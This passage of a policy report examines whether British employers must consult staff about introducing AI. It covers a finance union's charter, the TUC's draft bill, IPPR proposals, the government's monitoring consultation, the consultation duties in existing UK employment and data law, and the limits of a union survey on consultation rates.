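This is a good reason not to rely on pilots and surveys alone where there is a union. It does not help workers without a union, whose only chance to comment may be a survey. Employers can also combine the methods, and Acas advises them to hold early discussions with staff, unions and other worker representatives.

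If involving staff benefits employers, they might be expected to do it without outside pressure. The TUC (2026) argues that they often do not. It told MPs that AI had so far done little for productivity, mainly because employers leave workers out of decisions about how to introduce it. That probably overstates the effect of excluding workers. Rughani's list of the main obstacles began with old computer systems and badly organised data, followed by skills. On skills, an Accenture survey had found that 62% of employees who used generative AI at work every day had received no training from their employer.

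CIPD's research gives the unions some support on this point. CIPD surveyed more than 1,300 senior leaders and personnel managers in early 2026 and concluded that the more immediate constraint on AI adoption was how organisations managed change. Leaders had established skills in job design and employee engagement but were less confident about using them when AI changed people's work. HR Magazine's *HR must be more involved in AI implementation* covered separate CIPD research, which found that personnel departments took part in only 45% of projects to implement AI and were less likely to be involved than IT and purchasing departments. The managers who know most about consulting staff are therefore often absent from these projects, and a firm can neglect consultation without having decided against it.

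In its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, the British Retail Consortium wrote that voluntary guidance could adapt more easily to new technology than a binding code. It also acknowledged that guidance would give "rogue employers" little incentive to change.

### The duties employers already have

Employers can also argue that the law already covers the most serious risks. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), issued by European business groups, urged the parliament to reject proposed legislation on AI and algorithmic management. The groups said that the EU's AI Act, data protection law and labour laws already formed a comprehensive framework. British employers cannot make quite the same claim, because the AI Act is not part of British law, but they can point to existing duties on redundancies, personal data, discrimination and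 health and safety.

Dewar likewise told MPs that existing frameworks for financial regulation were a "credible baseline" for governing AI. The possible gap that worried NatWest was customers taking financial advice from AI tools. But these frameworks mainly protect customers and the stability of firms, so they do little to settle how much say a bank's staff should have.

Concern about duplication is reasonable. The UK government warns that even a code of practice on monitoring would give employers another set of expectations to follow, and could reduce clarity if it overlapped with existing guidance. A firm that has already assessed the data protection risks of its call-scoring software may see little point in explaining them again to a union.

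But the government also says that existing consultation duties apply only in limited circumstances and do not generally cover the routine adoption of workplace technology. The home insurer might have to assess the privacy risks of timing its handlers, and it would have to consult them if it planned enough redundancies. But it could probably keep them all and use the software to give them harder claims and a new daily target without consulting anyone, unless its recognition agreement requires consultation.

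## The case for a legal right to be consulted, and the government's position

An insurer that signed Aegis's charter would be promising to talk to its claims handlers before it bought new software, but nobody could make it keep the promise. The charter has no complaints process and no penalty. Managers could sign it and go on buying software as before, or a new chief executive could withdraw from it. Even a formal agreement between a British employer and a union is usually not enforceable in court unless both sides state in writing that it should be.

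The employers least likely to consult anyone are probably also the least likely to sign. In *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy* (2025), Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's policy lead on technology and AI, argues that a law would also help careful employers, because unscrupulous competitors could no longer exploit the lack of rights over technology. An insurer that worries about losing a month to consultation has less to fear if its rivals must consult as well. This works only if the law also covers rivals without a union.

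Most private-sector workers in Britain have no recognised union to present their employer with a charter. AI can also arrive without an obvious moment for consultation. Tsipursky (2026), in *Labour's workplace AI rules need a worker challenge right*, wrote that AI enters British workplaces "through the side door", as scheduling software, absence monitoring or call analysis. A manager who sees the purchase as a routine upgrade may forget that the firm signed a charter on AI.

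### The TUC's draft bill

On 18 April 2024 the TUC published the most detailed plan for a legal right to be consulted, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). In the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters turned TUC policy into draft legislation. Their advisory committee included unions, MPs from several parties, the CIPD and the technology trade body techUK, but the policy is the TUC's own. The text has no legal force, and a minister or MP would have to introduce it in Parliament before it could become law.

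Most of the bill's duties begin when an employer plans "high-risk decision-making". This means decisions about employees, other workers or jobseekers that AI makes or supports, and that could have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision would still count as high-risk if a manager signed it off at the end. The bill also lists types of decision that count as high-risk unless the employer can prove otherwise.

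The employer would then have to hold two sets of talks, each at least a month before the decisions begin. One would be with the staff themselves. The employer would assess the risks to health and safety, equality, data protection and human rights, share the assessment with staff, listen to their concerns, and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful.

The other consultation would be with workers' representatives. Under the union clauses of the TUC bill, these would come from the recognised union if there is one. If not, the employer could use elected representatives who already have the authority to speak for staff, or hold a new election. The employer would have to tell the representatives in writing what the system is for, what data and logic it uses and how its accuracy will be checked, and then consult them "with a view to reaching agreement". It would repeat both consultations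 every 12 months.

To use its claims software's timings in handlers' appraisals, the home insurer would probably have to do all this. It would need to find out from its supplier how the software scores people, or show a tribunal that special circumstances made this impracticable. The yearly cycle partly meets employers' complaint that AI tools change too often for consultation, because most updates could wait for the next round. Handlers might then have to put up with a bad update for months.

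Staff or their union could complain to an employment tribunal, normally within six months. The tribunal could declare that the employer had broken the law and order it to pay compensation. Allen and Masters left the maximum payment as "£xx", for ministers to fill in. A large insurer might treat £500 per handler as a minor cost of launching on time, but it would think harder about £10,000. The clause on complaints about union consultation also cites the wrong sections, so it would need redrafting before a union could rely on it.

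The bill has a larger gap on jobs. Its definition does not cover software that pays a burst-pipe claim, because that decision is about a customer. If the software left 50 handlers with nothing to do, the bill's duties might not apply until the insurer used AI to choose whom to dismiss. The duties also apply later than they would under Aegis's charter. The month is counted back from the first high-risk decision, so the insurer could already have signed the contract.

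### From consultation to bargaining

In August 2025 the TUC added a demand for bargaining rights. Cantwell-Corn's strategy still called for the bill's main provisions to become law, but also proposed changing the rules on statutory recognition. An order from the Central Arbitration Committee guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The TUC wants the guarantee to cover training, the organisation of work and new technology, including AI.

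An insurer under such an order would have to negotiate over its claims software as it does over pay. The strategy sets no notice period for these talks, and enforcement would presumably follow the existing recognition rules. The proposal would not change voluntary recognition agreements, and the TUC only encourages unions and employers to review what those cover.

Two other parts of the strategy would involve workers earlier. Cantwell-Corn proposes that employees elect a third of the board at companies with more than 250 staff, which would let their directors see a major software purchase before the company commits to it. The TUC also wants the government to support bargaining across whole industries. It cites European banking, where unions and employers' federations signed a joint declaration on AI in 2024 that includes training during working hours and limits on surveillance.

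A year later the TUC had gained places on official bodies but no new bargaining right over AI. According to the TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026), unions, including finance unions as Composite 11 had asked, were taking part in the government's new AI and Economics Institute and its AI Early Careers Alliance. The TUC also sat on a panel on responsible AI adoption in the public sector. In evidence to the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026, the TUC welcomed several government initiatives and again asked for statutory bargaining to cover AI.

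The 2026 Congress then carried Composite 13. The vote was unanimous, according to a message from the CWU in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). The composite's title combines the titles of two motions in the TUC's *Agenda Provisional Motions, Amendments and Nominations* (2026), one from Aegis and one from the CWU. The composite probably kept most of the two motions' demands, as Composite 11 had kept most of Aegis's the year before.

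In its motion, Aegis proposed a law requiring employers to "engage, consult and negotiate" with recognised unions before implementing AI that affects jobs, terms and conditions or ways of working. The one-line demand on Aegis's campaign page refers only to engagement over new technology. The law would cover the 50 handlers whose work disappears, whom the TUC's bill might miss. It would also cover much else, since even an AI assistant that drafts emails changes ways of working. Aegis also wanted compulsory assessments of the effects on the workforce and equality.

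Aegis proposed no penalty in its motion. The CWU, in its own motion, called for stronger enforcement powers for the Fair Work Agency, a public body that polices employment rights. An inspector could then act against an employer without waiting for a union or a nervous employee to bring a case. The CWU did not say what the fine should be, or whether the agency should be able to stop an employer from using a system.

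### Workers without a recognised union

The TUC's bill would extend consultation to the General Branch members whom Aegis's proposed law leaves out, through direct talks and elected representatives. Ministers could exempt the smallest businesses. A General Branch member could stand for election, but the employer would decide how many representatives there were and could choose to consult an existing staff forum instead.

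The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, also wants to cover the whole workforce. The main proposal in its May 2026 paper, *Strike while AI is hot*, is a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, "or even negotiate", over its introduction. The summary gives no notice period or penalty. IPPR (2026) wants ministers to make employers consult both workers and trade unions, so staff at an insurer without a union would at least learn which systems their employer was using.

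IPPR also addresses who would speak for these workers. It proposes a levy to pay for retraining and representation, and a digital wallet that each worker could spend on benefits such as training, legal help or union membership. A handler at a non-union insurer could use the money to join Aegis. The insurer would still not have to recognise the union, but the handler could get advice before the firm asked for comments on a 30-page risk assessment.

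Aegis may prefer the narrower law because a recognised union has trained representatives and is independent of the employer, whereas staff elected for one consultation may be neither trained nor independent. However, a duty that applies only to employers with a recognised union gives other employers another reason to avoid recognising one. The TUC and IPPR proposals are better on coverage.

### The argument that consultation is too weak

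Some trade unionists think even a well-enforced duty to consult would change little, because the employer can listen to everyone and then do what it had planned. industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, calls collective bargaining "the only way for workers to be effectively involved" in company decisions. It argues that workers meet management on an equal footing only in bargaining. It also acknowledges that AI tends to affect workers more positively when employers consult them, which suggests that "only" is too strong.

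Expecting negotiation to put the union on an equal footing with the insurer is also optimistic. A law can make an insurer negotiate, but it cannot give a union the members or strike support that might persuade the insurer to compromise. If few handlers belong to Aegis, the insurer may make one small concession and wait. Unlike consultation, though, negotiation still gives the union a chance to trade concessions.

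In 2023 Aegis supported a stronger demand. It was one of the unions behind the TUC's *Motion 42 and amendment, 43, 44 and amendment and 45 and amendment*, a composite motion that included a campaign against using AI at work "without explicit collective agreement". Taken literally, this would mean that an insurer needed a union's agreement before giving staff a translation tool, and that an employer with no union could not use AI at all. In its 2026 motion, Aegis asks for negotiation but does not say that an employer must reach agreement before going ahead.

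IPPR's proposals include seats for workers on company boards and a middle course it calls "Anglo co-determination". Co-determination means workers share in some management decisions. In Germany, for example, employers need the consent of the works council, a body elected by staff, on certain matters. A British version could require consent before an employer used call scores in disciplinary cases, but let the employer choose its claims software. This would be easier to defend than a general veto because the firm would still control the product and the budget its managers must answer for.

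Parliament could also ban a practice, which would protect workers whether or not they had a strong union. Allen and Masters would prohibit employers from using emotion recognition in high-risk decisions that harm staff. A building society could probably still transcribe its calls, but not mark an employee down because software detected irritation in their voice. For other high-risk decisions, their bill would let an individual ask for a review, normally within 28 days, by a trained person with the power to change the outcome. Tsipursky also argues that workers should have a right to challenge AI at work. Such a right helps people a system has already treated badly, but it gives staff no say in whether their employer buys the system.

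### Labour's promise on workplace surveillance

Labour came closest to promising a right of this kind in its Plan to Make Work Pay, its programme of employment reforms for the 2024 election. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) restates that the introduction of surveillance technology should be subject to "consultation and negotiation", with a view to agreement with trade unions, or with elected staff representatives where there is no union. IPPR, in *Negotiating the future of work surveillance*, called this commitment significant because British law gives workers little influence over such tools.

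Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* notes that ministers left the promise out of the Employment Rights Act 2025. They consulted the public on it separately, from 8 July to 30 September 2026. *UK government consults workplace monitoring technologies*, by the law firm Littler, described the consultation as the first significant step towards keeping Labour's commitments on surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. But the government also reopened the question of whether to legislate. In the consultation paper, ministers ask whether any intervention should have a regulatory basis, and every page is headed "Not government policy".

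The options differ greatly in strength. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consultation on new workplace monitoring technologies rules* (2026) explains that the duty to consult and negotiate would need a new Act, and that employment tribunals would enforce the duty. Employers that failed to comply could face protective awards, which are payments to the affected staff, according to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). The government might instead issue a statutory code of practice or publish guidance. Guidance would not fulfil Labour's promise of negotiation.

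Even a new Act might not cover the introduction of AI in general. The government defines monitoring technology as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. The definition includes software that allocates tasks or scores performance, with or without AI. It would cover the home insurer's timing of its handlers, who would have a right to negotiate over how their work was measured. A separate program that paid simple claims and recorded nothing about staff would fall outside the definition, so handlers would have no new right to discuss it, even if it did half the team's work.

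The CWU's reply used examples from the postal, telecoms, technology and financial services industries, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). The union argued that monitoring damages trust and health and increases sickness absence, and that employers bear much of the cost. The government had apparently not chosen an option by 3 December, when Hodge reported in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (2026) that it was still considering the matter.

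### What ministers have said about AI at work

The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and says this should go together with "high-quality, fair work". In the foreword to the monitoring paper, ministers Kate Dearden and Kanishka Narayan promised to put worker voice "at the heart of Britain's digital transition". The government also accepts much of the unions' practical argument. It says employers who inform and consult their staff are more likely to spot risks early, improve the design of a system and win trust in its results.

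The government's work on AI and jobs has so far produced advice and research, but no legal right for workers to be consulted. Besides the institute and the early careers alliance, it has set up a Future of Work Unit and made "pro-worker AI" a theme of its plans for AI adoption. The TUC welcomes these steps but points out that the AI bill in Labour's manifesto has not appeared. That bill might not have helped much here, because the manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, not for a home insurer buying claims software.

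A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but one now looks further away. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. An employer could meet a principle of human oversight by putting a manager in charge of its software, without consulting the staff who use it.

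Ministers do not appear to have either promised or ruled out a general duty to consult workers on AI. The closest they have come is a written answer on 9 June, *Conditions of Employment*, in which the employment rights minister, Dearden (2026), said that AI could raise wages and productivity but might also carry risks. She repeated the commitment to worker voice and said the government would work with unions, workers, employers and experts. The only specific measure she offered was the forthcoming consultation on monitoring.

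Parliament could add a duty to consult to employment law without waiting for an AI bill. The teachers' union NASUWT and the prison officers' union POA each submitted a motion to the 2026 Congress calling for a second Employment Rights Bill. Neither motion mentioned AI, but such a bill could include the duty to consult on monitoring that Labour promised, or the wider duty that Aegis wants.

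## What British law already requires when an employer introduces AI

Several British laws can require an employer to consult staff about a new AI system, but none applies simply because the employer has bought one. Each has its own trigger, such as a plan to cut jobs, a risk to health or a formal request from the workforce. What workers can demand therefore depends on how the software affects them, and often on whether anyone at the workplace has prepared to use the law.

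Suppose the home insurer employs 600 people at one site and wants to buy the claims software. It may plan to keep everyone, or to make 15, 40 or 120 people redundant.

### Consultation over redundancies

The strongest duty comes from section 188 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, which requires an employer to consult collectively if it proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days. The employer must consult the recognised union if that group of staff has one, and otherwise employee representatives, whom staff may have to elect. Acas warns in *When consultation is required* that an "establishment" can cover more than one workplace, but need not cover the whole organisation.

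The talks must cover ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their consequences, and the employer must aim for agreement. McDonald (2026), in *Collective redundancy consultation*, uses Jaguar Land Rover's plan to cut around 4,000 jobs as a reminder to employers that consultation is about more than who leaves and must start while staff can still influence the proposals.

The insurer would have to give the representatives written reasons for the proposed job cuts, the number and types of jobs at risk, and its method of choosing whom to dismiss. If the software was the reason, the insurer would have to say so. The Act does not specifically require it to hand over the supplier's contract or explain how the software ranks claims.

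Talks must begin "in good time", and at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. They usually have to start earlier, because an employer should finish consulting before it gives anyone notice. A handler with ten years' service has a right to ten weeks' notice, so for that handler to work the full notice period and leave on 30 June 2027, the talks would have to end by 21 April.

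If an employer breaks these rules, an employment tribunal can make a protective award of up to 180 days' pay to each affected employee, depending on how serious the failure was. The maximum rose from 90 days on 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act*. In a *Factsheet* on collective redundancy, the government said doubling the maximum would deter "unscrupulous employers" from deliberately avoiding consultation.

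The employer must also notify the government of its plans. Failing to do so is a criminal offence, for which directors can be personally liable. An insurer in an international group cannot excuse itself by saying that its parent company made the decision and withheld the information.

Section 188 counts only dismissals. Voluntary redundancies usually count, but posts that the employer leaves empty do not. If 40 handlers resigned over two years and the insurer replaced none of them, it would not have to consult anyone under this law. It could also dismiss 15 people every four months without reaching the threshold. An employer that gradually shifts work to software may therefore cut many jobs without triggering the duty to consult.

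### The same software with no job cuts, 15, 40 or 120

The table assumes that the first redundancies take effect on 30 June 2027 and that each handler earns £30,000 a year. The start dates are the latest the law allows, and "in good time" could well mean earlier.

| Planned redundancies | Duty under redundancy law | Latest date to start | Maximum protective award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
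| 15 | Individual consultation only | No fixed date, but before the decision is final | None |
| 40 | Collective consultation, and notice to the government | 31 May 2027 | About £590,000 |
| 120 | Collective consultation, and notice to the government | 16 May 2027 | About £1.8 million |

With no job cuts planned, redundancy law gives the handlers nothing, however much their work changes.

If the insurer plans 15 redundancies, it does not have to consult collectively unless an agreement with a union says so, though Acas still considers collective consultation good practice. The insurer should consult each person individually or risk unfair dismissal claims. Those talks need to happen while the employee can still affect the outcome, but they tend to concern that person's selection and any other job on offer. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held, in *Haycocks v ADP*, that employers have no general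 duty to consult the whole workforce over a small round of redundancies where staff have no union.

These individual claims are about to become more expensive for employers. Most employees now need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. Hill Dickinson, in its *Employment Rights Act 2025 tracker* (2026), expects the requirement to fall to six months on 1 January 2027, when the government will also remove the cap on compensation. The insurer would then have more reason to consult the 15 properly, but it would still have no duty to discuss the software with their colleagues.

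At 40 redundancies the full collective process applies. The maximum award for failing to consult, about £590,000, is close to half of what the insurer would save on those salaries in a year. An employer that cared only about money might still skip consultation, although a tribunal case would also bring legal fees and damage goodwill. The proportion is the same for 120 redundancies, because both the saving and the award rise with the number of people.

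An employer that already plans 30 redundancies cannot avoid the duty by announcing 15 in March and 15 in April, since it is proposing all 30 within 90 days. If it decides on the second group only later, it may not have to add the two groups together.

An insurer with five offices, by contrast, could cut 15 jobs at each, 75 in all, without collective consultation if each office counts as a separate establishment. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* adds a second trigger, based on total redundancies across the organisation, but ministers have not yet set the threshold. Hill Dickinson expects the change in April 2027 and reports that the government favours either a single threshold between 250 and 1,000 redundancies or a sliding scale starting at 250. Under either option, the 75 workers would still have no right to collective consultation.

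An insurer could also outsource its claims work to a company that runs the software. The claims handlers would then normally move to the new employer under the business transfer rules known as TUPE. Acas says that both employers must inform and consult representatives before the move, including on any planned changes to working practices. If they don't, a tribunal can award each affected employee up to 13 weeks' pay. Staff can therefore gain a right to be consulted that they would not have had if their own employer had installed the same software.

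### Buying the software before proposing the cuts

Aegis's main complaint about timing is that employers consult too late, and redundancy law allows this. The insurer, for example, might approve the business case in January 2026, sign the contract in March and launch the software in September. If it proposed 40 redundancies six months later, once it could see how many claims the software handled, the duty to consult would arise in March 2027, a year after it had committed itself to the product.

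The representatives could still propose ways to avoid the dismissals, and could in principle suggest giving up the software. By then, however, the insurer would have paid for it, moved its records across and perhaps promised the savings to shareholders. The handlers would have a realistic chance of winning retraining, better redundancy pay or fewer cuts. Clause 1 of the charter would have brought them into the discussion before January 2026, while the insurer could still have chosen a different product or bought nothing.

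A union might be able to show that the duty began earlier. In *UK Coal Mining v National Union of Mineworkers* (2007), a dispute over a colliery, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "proposing" fairly broadly. It held that an employer planning a closure that would inevitably cause redundancies had to consult on the reasons for the closure. If the insurer's January 2026 business case had already counted the salaries of 40 named posts as savings, a union could argue that the redundancies were part of the proposal from the start.

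The argument is harder to make for software than for a mine. Closing a colliery ends nearly every job there, whereas an insurer can say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not know what the software would do, or that it hoped to use the spare time to answer customers faster. The proof would be in board papers, which the union would probably not see until it had brought a claim. These cases give employers who already know they want fewer staff a reason to consult early, but they give little help to handlers whose employer genuinely has not decided.

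### A right that staff have to ask for

*The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004* are the existing law closest to what Aegis wants. They can require an employer to consult on decisions "likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation". Introducing the claims software would very probably qualify even if the insurer kept all 600 people, because it would change which claims the handlers deal with and how managers measure their work.

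The Regulations cover organisations with at least 50 employees, but they do not apply automatically. The employer can start the process, or staff can request it. According to *The Information and Consultation Regulations* by the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a valid request needs the support of 2% of employees, with a minimum of 15. Two per cent of the insurer's 600 staff is 12, so they would need the minimum of 15. They can send their requests to the CAC, which checks them against a staff list without telling the employer who signed.

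The employer and staff representatives then have time to negotiate an agreement on when the employer will consult staff. They can agree on almost any circumstances, so a weak agreement might leave out technology. If they fail to agree, or the employer refuses to negotiate, a standard set of duties applies.

Those standard duties are in some ways stronger than the charter. The insurer would have to supply information early enough for the representatives to study it, have managers at the right level meet them, and give a reasoned response to their opinion. It would also have to consult on changes to work organisation with a view to reaching agreement. To protect commercial secrets, the Regulations let an employer require representatives to keep information confidential, but the representatives can ask the CAC to decide whether that was reasonable.

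But the procedure is slow. If 15 of the insurer's staff had asked in January 2026, on the day the board approved the business case, and the insurer had refused to negotiate, the standard duties might not have applied until July. If it had negotiated without reaching an agreement, they might not have applied until April 2027. The timetable allows three months to begin negotiations, six to negotiate and up to six more before the standard duties take effect. The insurer would have signed the contract first in either case, so staff who want a say in buying AI need to make their request before they know their employer plans to buy any.

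An existing agreement can also block a request for a new one. If the insurer already has an agreement that covers all its employees and that they have approved, it may put the request to a ballot unless at least 40% of staff, or 240 people, made it. In a ballot, the request succeeds only if most voters back it and those supporters make up at least 40% of everyone entitled to vote. If it fails, staff cannot ask again for three years.

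Penalties are modest for a large company. The CAC can order an employer to comply but cannot suspend or delay the employer's plans, so the software could go live in the meantime. The employer can also face a one-off penalty of up to £75,000, equivalent to £125 for each of the insurer's 600 staff, but the staff receive none of it. Brightmine's *The ICE Regulations* contrasts this one-off penalty with the payments per employee under other consultation laws.

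Even under a well-established arrangement, the duty to consult can narrow when jobs are at risk. Once section 188 applies, the insurer can notify the representatives in writing that it will follow the redundancy procedure instead of the standard duty on work organisation. It would still have to consult them on the likely development of employment. This avoids duplicate meetings, but the two procedures may involve different people, since a recognised union has a right to take part in the redundancy talks.

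### Health and safety

Regulation 4A of the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 specifically requires an employer to consult union safety representatives "in good time" on how new technology will affect the health and safety of the people they represent. This duty expressly covers the planning stage. It applies regardless of the number of job cuts and without anyone having to collect signatures, so it may be the earliest duty that the insurer faces.

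The 1977 rules apply where a recognised union has appointed safety representatives, as Aegis's recognition agreements allow it to do. Other staff, including members of Aegis's General Branch, have similar rights under regulations from 1996. Acas notes that their employer can choose to consult them directly or consult representatives they have elected.

Office software can affect health. If it takes over the simple claims, handlers may spend all day with people whose homes have flooded or burned, while a timer runs on each case. Employers must assess work-related stress like any other risk. Safety representatives could therefore ask for longer breaks, a lower target or a mix of easy and difficult claims. They could not use this right to discuss the price of the software, the sharing of any savings or the number of redundancies, except where these affected health.

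Two safety representatives can also require the employer to set up a safety committee within three months. The committee could review each update to the claims software as it arrived, which would partly answer the employers' objection that AI changes too often for separate rounds of consultation.

Enforcement of the duty to consult is weak. An employer that fails to consult commits a criminal offence, but the Health and Safety Executive or, generally for offices, the local council has to decide to act. Prosecutions for failure to consult alone seem to be very rare. A safety representative at the insurer would have to persuade an inspector that a claims timer deserved attention alongside physical hazards such as asbestos and unsafe scaffolding.

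### What a recognised union can ask to know

A recognised union can ask an employer for information it needs for bargaining. The union must show that its representatives would be materially impeded without it and that disclosing it would be good industrial relations practice. The right covers only subjects on which the employer recognises the union. If the insurer's agreement covers pay and grading but not technology, the union could ask how many handlers will do only complex claims, since this bears on their grade. It probably could not ask for a list of the products the insurer is considering.

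The employer may refuse to disclose information that it received in confidence, or whose disclosure would seriously damage the business. A union can complain to the CAC, which can order disclosure and, if the employer still refuses, impose better terms and conditions for the staff concerned. The CAC cannot fine the employer. The published summary of Aegis's agreements does not list the subjects they cover, so it is unclear how much the union could ask about AI.

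The government simplified statutory recognition in April 2026, but the law still guarantees bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays. If the Central Arbitration Committee has imposed the method of bargaining as well as recognition, the employer must also consult the union on training every six months. The union could then ask who will learn to use a new AI system and when. Employers that recognise a union voluntarily don't have this duty, so the union has to negotiate for the same consultation.

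### Monitoring and automated decisions

If the insurer's timings can be linked to individual handlers, they are personal data, and data protection law applies whether or not anyone loses a job. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for staff, the insurer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before the monitoring starts. The assessment must describe what the software records, explain why this is necessary, and set out the risks and how the insurer will reduce them.

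The law requires the employer to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate". In 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, said that employers should do so unless they have a good reason not to. This is a form of consultation before the monitoring starts, but the insurer decides whether it is appropriate, does not have to aim for agreement and need not publish the assessment.

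Parliament has relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Until February 2026, a company could generally use software alone to make a significant decision about someone only if the person had explicitly consented, the decision was necessary for a contract, or another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this restriction except for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

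In exchange, the employer must provide safeguards. If the software alone decided to dismiss a slow handler, the insurer would have to tell the handler, listen to any objections, provide a human review on request and let the handler contest the decision. The Act treats a decision as automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement". A dismissal would probably still count as automated if a manager approved every recommendation without reading it, though the regulator or a court would have to judge each case.

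Clause 3 of the charter goes further than these legal safeguards, which end once a person is meaningfully involved. If a manager looked at the handler's timings, thought about them and then decided to dismiss the handler, the safeguards would not cover that decision, although ordinary unfair dismissal law still would.

Data protection law carries by far the largest fines in this area. The regulator can impose up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on automated decisions, and up to half as much for failing to carry out an impact assessment. However, the law mostly gives rights to individuals, and nothing in it entitles the handlers as a group to discuss whether the insurer should buy the software.

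### What the Employment Rights Act adds

The Employment Rights Act 2025 strengthens unions and raises the cost of breaking existing rules, but it does not create a duty to consult on technology. It increases the protective award, and Hill Dickinson reports that since 1 October 2026 workers have had six months, up from three, to bring most tribunal claims. From 1 January 2027 employers will have to tell workers of their right to join a union.

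New limits on "fire and rehire", the practice of dismissing staff and taking them back on worse terms, are due in March 2027, two months later than the government had planned. Under these limits, if an insurer wanted to pay handlers less because AI now did the difficult part of the job, dismissing those who refused and rehiring them at the lower rate would be automatically unfair unless the business was in serious financial trouble. The limits would not usually cover a higher daily target, because targets are rarely part of the contract.

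The same reform will make it automatically unfair, with the same exception, to replace employees with agency workers or contractors who do substantially the same job, but it does not cover replacing them with software. The insurer would probably break the new rule if it dismissed 15 handlers and brought in 15 contractors. If it gave the handlers' claims to an AI system instead, it would face only the ordinary law on redundancy and unfair dismissal.

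### How often workers use these rights

Employers are therefore right that the law already gives workers ways to influence new technology before any redundancies. The 2004 Regulations and safety law can both apply while an insurer is still planning. But the Regulations take effect only if employees make a request or the employer volunteers, and the safety duty does little in practice unless someone at the workplace insists on it.

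Nobody has a full count of the agreements made under the Regulations, because employers do not have to register them. The Regulations appear to be little used. Few disputes have reached the CAC, although this could also mean that some employers consult their staff without trouble. A request originally needed the support of 10% of employees, which would have meant 60 people at the insurer. The government reduced the figure to 2% in April 2020, as Matthew Taylor's 2017 review of working practices had recommended.

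Under the standard duties, the insurer's 600 employees would elect 12 representatives, none of whom would have to belong to a union. A union might fear that such a body would compete with it or give the employer a friendlier group to consult. But for workers without a recognised union, it is an advantage that representatives don't have to be union members.

There is even less evidence on safety law and impact assessments, but GMB (2025), a large general union, described one relevant case. In a paper for a staff consultative committee at the City of London Corporation, it wrote that it had recently requested risk assessments for the introduction of AI and had not received any, even though it already had this formal committee in which to complain. GMB did not say which law, if any, it had relied on, and the paper does not include the employer's side.

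A new right of access may make the older rights easier to use. Since 30 October 2026, a union has been able to ask to enter a workplace to meet, represent and recruit staff, even if it has no members there. HSF Kramer explains that the right applies where an employer and its associated companies have at least 21 workers between them, and that the union can go to the CAC if talks on access fail. Aegis could ask to visit an insurer that does not recognise it and show the staff how to collect 15 names. The right is five weeks old, so it is too early to say whether unions will use it this way.

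## How many workers are consulted about AI

British employers generally do not have to record whether they consulted staff about new software, so almost all the evidence on how often they consult comes from surveys. Few surveys ask about consultation, and those that do come from unions and a campaigning platform. Aegis's survey appears to be the only one with a figure for finance workers in Britain.

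### The missing fifth in the Aegis survey

Among respondents, 38.5% told Aegis of consultation or engagement, while Insurance Post says 40% reported no consultation. That leaves about a fifth of respondents unaccounted for.

Some of them probably answered "don't know". Others may have had nothing to report, since 85% said AI or new technology was coming into their area of work, which leaves up to 15% with none. The charter gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of replies. Aegis's campaign page links to a results document that may contain both, but attempts to open the file failed.

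About a fifth of respondents answered neither yes nor no, so the 38.5% who said yes does not mean that the other 61.5% were not consulted. Among those who answered yes or no, 49% said yes. If everyone who said yes was among the 85% with new technology coming in, the share within that group was about 45%. Both figures are better for employers than the headline 38.5%, but still well short of what the charter asks for.

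Members may also have interpreted the question differently, since "AI or new technology" could include a new telephone system. Some may not know whether their employer consulted anyone. Suppose the home insurer spent a month discussing its claims software with 12 staff representatives, who told few of their colleagues. The insurer would have consulted its workforce, but most of the 600 employees would answer "no" or "don't know". A handler at another firm who once received an email inviting "feedback" might answer "yes".

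### Who replied

Insurance Post called the survey "large-scale", which for a union of 4,276 members could mean several hundred replies or a few thousand. If, for example, 400 members had replied and they were a random sample of the membership, the sampling error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way, and the true share would probably lie between 34% and 43%.

But members chose whether to answer. Of the 400 who replied, 154 said yes, and the survey has no data on the other 3,876 members. The true share could be anywhere from just under 4%, if none of those members had seen any consultation, to 94%, if all of them had. Even with 2,000 replies, which would reduce the sampling error to 1.6 points, the true share could still be anywhere from 18% to 71%.

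These extremes are very unlikely, so it is more useful to consider a moderate bias. Members whose employer had consulted staff might be half as likely to reply as other members, because they had less to complain about. The true share would then be about 56%. But workplace representatives are more likely than most members to answer a union survey, and employers consult them first. If members who had seen consultation were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be about 24%.

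The first kind of bias seems more probable, because the survey was called "AI Starts with Workers" and was part of a campaign. The figure is good evidence that AI has reached many Aegis members without their being consulted, but it is not enough to show that this is true of most of them. The members work for a handful of employers, so one large company with an unusually good or bad record could change the average a lot. The charter does not break the results down by employer.

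### Finance workers in Sweden, Australia and Ireland

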